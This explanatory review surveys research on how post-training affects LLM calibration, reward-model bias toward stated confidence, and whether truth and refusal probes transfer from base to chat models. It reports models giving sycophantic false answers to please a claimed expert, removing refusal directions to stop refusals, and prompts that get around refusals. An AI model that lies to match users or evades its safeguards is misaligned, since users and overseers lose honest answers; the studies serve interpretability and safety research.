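Llama 2's chat models went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing them with their base models cannot show which stage is responsible for any difference. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of the two stages by training their own models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an earlier base model from Meta, on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant. Alpaca is a synthetic set of example responses that an OpenAI model expanded from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant is a set of conversations written by volunteers. The researchers cut the two sets to equal size and trained for three passes over the data.

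One study measured expected calibration error (ECE) on three tasks: predicting a word in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration on all three. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, usually grew with each pass over the data, and was much smaller with LoRA than when all the weights were updated. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model caused no significant further harm, even after three passes.

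This need not contradict the theory, because repeated passes over a small, repetitive set of examples may well continue past the point where loss on new text starts to rise. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the harm to the fitting process, and suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its responses are similar to one another.

Their finding about RLHF is less secure. They ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which had limited the loss of calibration in their own fine-tuning experiments, so updating all the weights might have done more harm. They also started from the Alpaca model, which had already lost much of its calibration, and took their preferences from GPT-4's rankings of responses, not human raters. Mild preference tuning may do little further harm to a model that is already poorly calibrated, but this doesn't establish that preference tuning is harmless.

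Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, also started from LLaMA-7B and reached nearly the opposite result. They fine-tuned it on about 12,000 example responses from the Dolly dataset and measured calibration on MMLU. They sorted the probabilities of all four options into ten groups, plotted the share of correct options in each, and took the mean squared distance from perfect calibration. The base model scored 0.0212. Fine-tuning on examples lowered this to 0.0081, and RLHF on top of that raised it to 0.0102.

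The square roots of these numbers give the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, which is easier to judge. The gap is about 15 percentage points for the base model, 9 after fine-tuning and 10 after RLHF. The increase after RLHF is tiny, and a different choice of groups might erase it. Mukobi and colleagues also applied RLHF directly to the base model, and calibration improved slightly. But that run didn't significantly raise the reward it was supposed to maximise, so it is poor evidence about the effects of successful preference tuning.

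The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Zhu and colleagues found that the model they fine-tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model after one pass, and became worse only with further training. They suggest that it had become better at following the test instructions. The example responses may teach the exam format to a base model that does not reliably follow it, before further training begins to worsen calibration. The studies also use different measures. ECE weights each group of answers by its size, whereas the squared distance that Mukobi and colleagues use seems to count every group equally, so a handful of very confident answers can have a large effect.

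SuperHF, the method their paper is named for, draws sixteen responses from the model, has a reward model pick the best, and trains on that response with a prediction loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Applied to the fine-tuned model, it improved the calibration score from 0.0081 to 0.0050, while RLHF made it worse. Mukobi and colleagues speculate that the prediction loss may be the reason. This is doubtful, because the loss only rewards matching the training text, which a reward model has already selected. If the model gives an answer 60% of the time and the reward model always prefers it, that answer is selected in practically every round of sixteen, so a model that matched the selected responses perfectly would be extremely overconfident. The penalty probably protected calibration more than the loss did. The training prompts were also mostly requests to an assistant,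 so training may have changed the probabilities of exam letters only as a side effect.

In the Mistral comparison described earlier, the DPO model lost the calibration that the SFT model had kept, which suggests that preference tuning caused the loss. But supervised fine-tuning repeated several times on narrow data can also cause serious miscalibration, and a light round of RLHF can add very little. These results therefore don't support a general claim that either stage is the cause. How strongly developers apply each stage, and on what data, probably matters more than which stage it is.

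Developers also add a chat template, which wraps each message in markers that show whether it comes from the user or the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, together with Manuel Mager, had tested the template's effect a few months earlier in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave MMLU questions to the base and instruct versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). The instruct models answered once in the same plain format as the base models and once in the chat template.

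Averaged over the six pairs, the ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruct models in the plain format, and 0.22 with the template. The template accounted for about a sixth of the total increase. Accuracy rose by about 4 points from the base models to the instruct models in the plain format, and by about 1 more point with the template.

Post-training worsened calibration in all six pairs, but the size of the effect varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one pair. Calibration error in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.06 to 0.08 in the plain format and 0.11 with the template. In Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.06 to 0.38 in the plain format and 0.42 with the template. The study doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, because the instruct models had been through their developers' full post-training recipes.

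### Confidence in words

Most people never see a model's probabilities, only its stated confidence. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence could be a better guide to correctness than the probabilities in five preference-tuned models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

Tian and colleagues used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They estimated the models' semantic confidence from ten sampled answers, because the companies did not release token probabilities for most of these models. They also asked each model to write its best guesses with a probability for each, and took the guess with the highest probability. The table shows the calibration error of both measures when the models gave four guesses.

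| Model | TriviaQA, agreement of samples | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, agreement of samples | SciQ, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling in every case except Claude 1 on TriviaQA, where the two were practically equal. Asking for several guesses helped a lot on SciQ, where ChatGPT's error with a single guess was 0.234, almost as bad as the error from sampling. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The effect may also be partly mechanical, because a model that divides its probability among four guesses has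 less left for its top guess.

Fitting a temperature to the sampled confidences did not make them well calibrated, and for ChatGPT on SciQ it reduced the error only from 0.256 to 0.180. This is probably partly because the estimated confidence is exactly 1 when all ten samples agree, and no temperature can change a confidence of 1 or 0. The temperature adjustment that worked for Kadavath and colleagues used the model's actual probabilities, in which even a rival answer at 0.01 affects the result.

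Stated confidence did less well at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions on which it was most confident, averaged over every possible cut-off. Switching from agreement to stated confidence with four guesses lowered this score for Claude 1 from 0.915 to 0.814 on TriviaQA and from 0.786 to 0.667 on SciQ. The score also fell for Llama 2 on both datasets, and for Claude 2 and (marginally) GPT-4 on SciQ. A model can be well calibrated by giving every answer a confidence close to its overall accuracy, and some of the calibration gain in the table may come from this.

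TruthfulQA is the most important exception for the question of truth and assertability. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, its samples will agree on it. GPT-4's discrimination score here was 0.462 from agreement and about 0.62 from stated confidence, and it used noticeably less confident expressions than on the other two sets. So GPT-4's stated confidence reflected something that the agreement among its samples did not. This may have been a better estimate of the truth, or only a learned habit of writing cautiously when a question looks like a trap. The calibration error remained high, at 0.198 even with four guesses.

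Tian and colleagues did not ask the base models for stated confidence, so their results don't show that preference tuning improves it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* makes that comparison, and the tuned models are worse calibrated. When the models had to state their confidence in an answer as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruct models with the chat template. Both are very poor, and much worse than every entry in the table above except a few on SciQ, which come closest.

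The design explains much of this. Tian and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their own guesses. In the 2026 study, models rated each of four options separately, and only one was correct, so a model that wrote "86%" every time would have an ECE of 0.61, the same as the instruct models' average. The 2026 design tests whether a model will rate a wrong answer as unlikely when shown one, and the tuned models mostly failed to do so.

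The same experiment also placed the same answer text either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had already given that answer, or in the user's message. The instruct models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of "true", 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The effect again varied between models. For stated percentages, it was only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B but 35 in Qwen3 30B.

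Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a language model normally has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from someone else's. The markers in a chat template provide one, and post-training on conversations apparently makes the model more confident in text marked as its own. A confidence estimate obtained from the assistant's turn therefore partly reflects whose answer it is, regardless of whether the answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking how likely it is to be right, which improves calibration without retraining.

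### Reward models that like confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, examined the reward as a possible source of this verbal overconfidence. They compared Llama 3 8B tuned with RLHF and Tulu 2 7B tuned with DPO to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of each model before preference tuning. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a fairly wide range of ratings, whereas the preference-tuned models mostly gave ratings near the top. This comparison isolates the preference stage, unlike most comparisons of base and chat models.

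Leng and colleagues then tested the reward models directly. They took pairs of responses in which one had been labelled better, and added a line to each with a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse response had a high score and the better one had a low score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

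They found the same bias towards high confidence scores when they ranked responses with a DPO model. DPO trains no separate reward model, but the reward that a tuned model has implicitly learned for a response can be calculated from the response's probabilities before and after tuning. Up to a constant, it is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

Leng and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF on prompts that did not ask for a confidence score, and the model still became more overconfident when they asked for one afterwards. The reward model's higher scores for lines such as "Confidence: 9" are therefore unlikely to have directly caused this increase. A plausible explanation is that raters prefer assured prose in general, reward models score it higher, and the model learns to state higher confidence scores as well. The experiment that added confidence scores to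 responses does not test this explanation.

Their attempts to fix the problem give better evidence that the reward matters. In one method, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − average) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response earns one unit more than average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the model's reward, and a stated confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. The signs are reversed for a response one unit below average.

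Both methods gave lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B across six question sets, with similar accuracy. They also did better than a version of RLHF whose prompts asked for confidence but whose reward model was unchanged, so the prompts alone do not explain the improvement. With the retrained reward model, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on grade-school mathematics was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

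Neither method uses an answer key. The model learns to be confident when the reward model scores a response highly, and its confidence matches the facts better only because high-scoring responses are more often correct. If raters shared a mistake, the same training would teach the model to be confident in it. Improved calibration on ordinary test questions therefore doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence follows the truth or the reward model's score. Finding out whether a tuned model also claims things that its own activations represent as false requires tests in which the truth and the user's wishes conflict.

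### A search for the mechanism

The reward explains why training might make a model more overconfident, but not what changes inside the network. Du and colleagues examined one candidate, entropy neurons, a small group in the last layer that earlier researchers had identified as regulating a model's uncertainty.

Every neuron in that layer adds something to the activations from which the network computes a score for each possible next token. An entropy neuron adds a lot, but almost entirely in directions that have little direct effect on the scores. It affects them indirectly, because the network rescales the activations to a standard size before scoring (layer normalization). When a neuron adds a large amount in one of these directions, the rescaling shrinks everything else, and all the token scores move closer together. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities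 are 0.88 and 0.12. If the neuron causes both scores to halve, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The tokens stay in the same order, and the effect is the same as using a temperature of 2.

The repair by temperature suggests that preference tuning sharpens a model. Weakening entropy neurons could explain this, because it would make the model more confident across the board. Du and colleagues looked for these neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They found largely the same ones in both versions, with similar distributions, and conclude that entropy neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence.

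The overlap rules out that post-training brings in a new set of such neurons or stops using the old one. It is weaker evidence against the same neurons responding less strongly to the same questions after tuning. Testing this would require recording their activity on the same questions before and after tuning, or switching them off in both models and comparing how much the confidence changes.

Entropy neurons could explain at most part of the change in Llama 2 7B, because Cox and colleagues found that its chat version was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A general rescaling of token scores can make a model too confident, but it keeps each question's answers in the same order and preserves most of the ranking between questions. If the loss of discrimination is real and not a result of drawing only twelve samples, post-training must also have changed the relative scores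 of particular answers. The chat model's greater sensitivity to paraphrase also suggests this.

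## Truth probes moved between base and chat models

In the same study as their search for entropy neurons, Du and colleagues tested whether post-training changes how a model represents truth. Probes fitted to a base model and applied without refitting to its tuned versions worked about as well as probes fitted to each tuned model.

### The transfer results

The main experiments used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's base model, Meta's Instruct model, and an SFT model that the Tülu 3 project trained from the same base. Meta didn't build its Instruct model from this SFT model, and the two were trained on different data, so differences between them don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Du and colleagues repeated the tests on the base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B.

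The researchers used six sets of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India", "The giraffe is a crustacean" and "Cacti store water in their ears". The sets ranged from 164 to 1,496 statements. To test a probe on one set, the researchers computed its direction from the other five, so a probe could not succeed on chemical symbols by memorising which words appear in true statements about them.

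Du and colleagues computed the direction by Marks and Tegmark's method, using the activations over the last token, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. According to the main text, four labelled examples came before each statement, but according to an appendix, the researchers computed the directions from bare statements and added the examples only when they steered the models. The appendix is probably right, since it is more specific. Either way, every version of a model received the same text.

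The table gives the percentage of statements that each probe classified correctly in the Llama models.

| Test set | Base model, own probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
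| Animal classes | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Element symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

The base probe did better than the tuned model's own probe in eight of the twelve comparisons. Its largest deficit was 2.3 points, on animal classes, or about four of the 164 statements. In Mistral, it trailed the Instruct model's own probe by at most 0.2 points and led by more than 4 points on Spanish words and element symbols.

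A borrowed probe can beat one fitted to the model itself because each direction is estimated from five sets of statements about other topics and partly reflects peculiarities of those sets. If the two probes are noisy estimates of nearly the same direction, each will sometimes do better than the other.

The largest change in the table is for the city statements, of which the base probe classified 81% correctly in the base model and 96% in the Instruct model. The probe's direction was the same, so the activations must have changed. The tuned model may separate true and false statements more widely along that direction, or the activations may have shifted so that the cut-off fell in a better place. The AUROC could distinguish these explanations, unlike accuracy.

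### Steering with a borrowed direction

A probe may detect information that the model never uses, so Du and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a tuned model outputs. While Llama processed a false statement, they added the truth direction to its activations at layers 8 to 12, and for true statements they subtracted it. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The effect on false statements is then

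effect = (D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model became certain of TRUE. If steering raises D from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7 / 1.9, or 0.89. A matching formula applies to true statements.

In the Instruct model, the base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90 on the six sets, and the model's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88. The two directions' effects differed by at most 0.04 on any one set, and by at most 0.02 in the SFT model and in Mistral. In one example, the base direction made Llama Instruct answer FALSE to "The city of Paris is in France" with a probability that rounds to 1, and TRUE to "The city of Paris is in China" with a probability of 0.94.

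This is stronger evidence than the probe accuracies because it shows that the tuned model's later layers still respond to the base model's direction.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues copied activations from one model's run on a true statement into a different model's run on a false one. Copying from a base model to a tuned model almost always moved the answer towards TRUE, but copying from a tuned model to its base often did not. They conclude that tuned models keep the base model's representations of facts and add new ones. A frozen base probe can't detect a new representation unless that representation also changes the activations along the probe's direction.

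### Refusal as a control

Du and colleagues also tested whether a refusal direction transfers, which helps to show whether any direction from a base model would transfer, regardless of what it represents. They found this direction the same way, by subtracting a model's average activations on 128 harmless requests from its average on 128 harmful ones. Removing the direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows the share of 100 test replies that opened with a stock refusal, such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

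| Model | Harmful requests, unsteered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, unsteered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

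In Llama Instruct and Gemma, the base model's direction had little effect, but each model's own direction had a large effect. So the method can detect when a direction doesn't transfer.

Refusal directions transferred from base to tuned models with mixed results, although Du and colleagues conclude that they transfer poorly. Removing the base direction from Qwen reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, most of the reduction that Qwen's own direction achieved. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues call this an abnormal case and suggest that SFT models may be more prone to refuse, and that later preference tuning may have reduced this tendency in Llama Instruct. The SFT and Instruct models come from different developers, so comparing them can't test that explanation.

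Refusal is also an imperfect control for truth. Llama's base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. The base model may have had too little refusal behaviour for the subtraction to capture, in which case post-training created a representation rather than replacing one. The prompts also differed between versions, whereas the truth statements were identical. Du and colleagues gave the tuned models their official chat templates but wrote templates for the base models, and they took the direction from a different token in each version of Llama. The refusal experiment therefore shows that transfer can fail, but not that post-training preserves truth better than it preserves other features under the same conditions.

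### How a direction can rotate without breaking its probe

Du and colleagues also report that the truth directions of the base and tuned models have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. But a frozen probe can still work even if the direction has rotated far.

Suppose that in a base model the averages of true and false statements are 2 units apart along one axis and equal along a second. Suppose also that the activations in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The truth direction is then (2, 0), and the probe's AUROC is 0.92. If tuning changes the difference between the averages to (2, 1.15), the direction rotates by 30°. The frozen probe uses only the first coordinate, where the gap is still 2, so its AUROC stays at 0.92. A probe refitted to the tuned model would use both coordinates and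 reach 0.95. The direction rotates in this example because tuning added information that separates the classes, not because it removed any that the frozen probe uses.

The frozen probe does lose accuracy if the difference rotates without getting longer. If it rotates by 30°, to (1.73, 1), the gap along the first axis is 1.73 and the AUROC falls to 0.89. A 60° rotation would lower the AUROC to 0.76, and a 90° rotation would lower it to chance. In both examples with a 30° rotation, the frozen probe keeps 87% of the gap available to a refitted probe, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87.

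Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both rotation and accuracy, though for probes that detect harmful requests, not truth. The study covers four base models and, for each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. The safe requests deliberately contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Each test used types of request that were not in the probe's training data. Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The table gives the angle between the base model's safety direction and its successor's, and the change in the frozen probe's AUROC. A model's safety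 direction is the difference between its average activations on unsafe and safe requests.

| Base model | XSTest AUROC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: change on XSTest | Distilled: change on OR-Bench | Chat: angle | Chat: change on XSTest | Chat: change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
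| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The changes range from −0.015 to +0.053 and show no clear relation to the angles. The XSTest margins are wide enough to hide a loss of a few hundredths, so Tsatsos claims only that the observed accuracy was similar, not equivalent. Each successor's own probe also scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher on XSTest than the base model's probe did on the base model. As in the example with the difference (2, 1.15), the successors seem to separate the two classes slightly better than their base models.

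An angle of 35° is small for a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always within a degree or two of perpendicular. The rotation was also not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median, and distillation rotated these by comparable amounts.

The frozen probes also did better in the distilled models than the cosine rule predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation available to a refitted probe, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weights, so part of the rotation may have been in directions the probe ignores. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it rests on four models, and the chat models did not show it consistently.

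For truth probes, then, a high cosine similarity is neither necessary nor very informative on its own. Applying the probe is a better test, and Du and colleagues did that too.

### A probe can transfer and still track the wrong thing

Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that used only the text of each request. On XSTest, the best of these classifiers, which was based on short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.88 to 0.93 for the base probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64, against 0.67 to 0.84 for the base probes, and was only 0.03 below the Llama probe. At their default cut-off, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

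The probes transferred well even though they partly detected the appearance of harm. A direction that represented assertability could likewise pass every transfer test that Du and colleagues ran.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found a direction of this kind that survived chat tuning. They studied numbers that chat models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the share of women in an occupation. They asked the base versions of Yi 6B and two Gemma 2 models for these numbers. They then trained probes to predict each base model's answers from its activations on a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. Finally, they applied the frozen probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the numbers those models gave when a prompt got around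 their refusals.

For many questions, probes fitted to the base model predicted the chat model's answers about as well as probes fitted to the chat model itself. The base probes did best on countries and often did poorly on political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases the chat model's own probe also did poorly. In Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's own probes typically correlated at about 0.7 with its answers, and a few exceeded 0.9.

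Many of these questions have no reliable correct answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained the probes on the model's own answers, whether or not those were true. Their results therefore show that a direction that predicts only what a model would say can still work after tuning.

### When base-model features fail to transfer

Truth and refusal are only two of thousands of directions, and sparse autoencoders can test many more of them. These small networks learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. If an autoencoder trained on a base model can also rebuild a chat model's activations, most of the base model's features are probably still present in the chat model.

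Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, ran this test on three pairs of models. They replaced the activations in a middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained, on a scale where deleting the activations scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the autoencoder trained on the base model scored 98.85% and the one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. These figures exclude unusually large activations, which the autoencoders reconstructed badly. Those made up less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly on special tokens, such as the one that opens a text.

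In the first-generation Gemma 2B, however, the base autoencoder scored only about 25% on the chat model, while the chat model's own autoencoder scored more than 99%. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to unusually large differences between the base and chat weights. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that in the later Gemma 2 9B, base autoencoders worked almost as well as those trained on the instruction-tuned model. Whether a base model's features transfer therefore depends on how much chat training changed its weights. Du and colleagues tested truth directions in only two families, and neither is known to have changed as much as the first Gemma 2B.

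Even where the features survive, tuning may change when they are active. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) trained autoencoders on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The autoencoders left 7 to 8 percentage points more of the variation in activations unexplained on chat models processing chat data than on base models processing ordinary text. On the 13% to 17% of tokens where a base model's activations differed most from those of its chat version, the autoencoders still captured much of what was specific to the chat model, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 10% to 50%.

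Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Using a single autoencoder trained on the base model, they listed the 64 features most specific to harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 most specific in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. A combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, and removing that combination from the chat model largely stopped it from refusing. A combination of the base model's 64 features had a similarity of only 0.34, and removing it had much less effect.

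This helps explain why a base model's refusal direction can fail in a tuned model, even though the tuned model's direction is built largely from features the base model already had. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a base autoencoder for a Gemma model reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after the autoencoder was trained further on chat data.

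A truth direction could change in a similar way. After post-training, it might still separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in China" but respond differently to flattery, disputed claims or a user's mistaken belief, and a test on simple facts would not detect the difference.

### What easy statements and a shared prompt leave untested

Du and colleagues used simple, unambiguous statements, which suit their question of whether the truth direction persists. But uncontroversial facts can't separate truth from common belief, a limit Marks and Tegmark acknowledged in their own statements. The results therefore can't show what happens to the direction when truth and approval conflict.

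They also don't rule out that the direction represents probable text rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark addressed this possibility with negated sentences. Du and colleagues used negated sentences to locate where the models store facts, but none of the six sets in their probe and steering tests is negated. Testing on a new topic doesn't help, because false statements are usually less likely than true ones on every topic. Base models learn to predict likely text and tuned models still can, so a direction for probable text might well transfer between them.

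Because the prompt was the same for every checkpoint, differences between checkpoints can't come from differences in the text. But people usually talk to tuned models through a chat template, and the truth experiments presented statements as plain text. A truth direction might behave differently when a statement appears in a user's message or in the model's own reply, as confidence does. Tsatsos also used plain text for the harmful requests, so those experiments don't help with this question. Only the refusal test used chat templates, and transfer was weakest there, though the templates may not be the reason.

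In the steering tests, the model saw four worked examples and then chose between TRUE and FALSE. Changing its answer from FALSE to TRUE shows that the direction affects this judgement, but not whether the model would act as though the statement were true, for example by recommending a Chinese visa for a trip to Paris after labelling "Paris is in China" TRUE.

Du and colleagues also dropped a version of Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning because its performance on the truth statements was close to random guessing, though its results might have been informative. In a separate test with negated Spanish sentences, the same model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's truth direction, or the model may have kept the direction but lost the ability to use it.

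None of the truth experiments included a reasoning-trained model. The distilled models that Tsatsos studied don't count as such, because they had no reinforcement learning of their own. In an earlier run, with a less fully documented procedure, Tsatsos tested models trained from the same kinds of base by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, the activations of these models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the base probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002.

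Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because a model that has barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. The models came from a single project, so they don't show that reinforcement learning generally leaves activations nearly unchanged. But researchers who test truth probes after reasoning training also need to measure how much the training changed the model, because a probe may keep working only because the model barely changed.

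## Tests in which the truth and the user's wishes conflict

The transfer tests used plain factual statements, with no user pressing for a false answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on answers given under that pressure. Their probes transferred well between quite different kinds of statement, but did little better than chance on answers that a chat model had changed to match the user's.

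### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of conflict

Ying and colleagues began with true and false statements of five kinds. Definitional statements depend on the meanings of words ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical statements depend on facts about the world, and logical statements depend on valid inference. Fictional statements are true or false within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and ethical statements concern conduct that most people judge right or wrong. For the first four kinds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote claims and a false version of each, about 1,200 statements per kind. The researchers removed poor ones by hand and recorded activations while the model processed each claim as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The ethical examples came from an existing benchmark.

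The sycophancy dataset uses multiple-choice questions from the science, mathematics and medical parts of MMLU. The researchers first asked each question on its own and took the model's answer as its belief. They then asked it again in the voice of an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor with a Princeton doctorate, who names one of the options as the answer. If the expert's option differs from the model's first answer and the model switches to it, the new answer counts as a sycophantic lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert names the model's first answer, and the model repeats it.

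The model therefore agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, so a probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, a probe has to detect which of the two answers differs from the one the model gave without pressure. The label depends on that earlier answer, not on the facts. But the results were much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, for which every changed answer is false.

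In the expectation-inverted dataset, true and false statements come after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank these examples backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked whether the statement met the user's expectation would score near 1.

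### Where the fact probes fail

The main experiments used the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were logistic regressions on layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply. Logistic regression learns its weights from the labelled examples instead of subtracting one average from another.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and the probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's statements. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the same probes scored about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted examples.

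Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on sycophantic answers scored 0.60 on definitions. The probe trained on expectation-inverted examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which is well below chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so it seems to have learned something about literal truth with the labels swapped. The fact probes, however, scored 0.55 on the expectation-inverted examples. This fits neither literal truth nor the user's expectation, which suggests that the instruction to pretend disrupts whatever they detect.

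The fact probes may have failed on sycophancy partly because the format and difficulty changed. They were trained on short sentences about familiar matters, but the sycophancy test applied them to replies that end in an option letter, often on university-level questions. Testing them on the same questions and replies with no expert in the prompt would show how much of the loss comes from this change.

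The examples are also unusual. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and more often when it had been unsure or wrong to begin with. Changing an uncertain answer because a professor disagrees is not obviously lying.

### One general direction, or several added together

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best probe for that dataset alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, even though training on any one kind of statement fails to find it. This conclusion is central to their "spectrum" hypothesis, which holds that the same activations contain general, narrow and intermediate truth directions.

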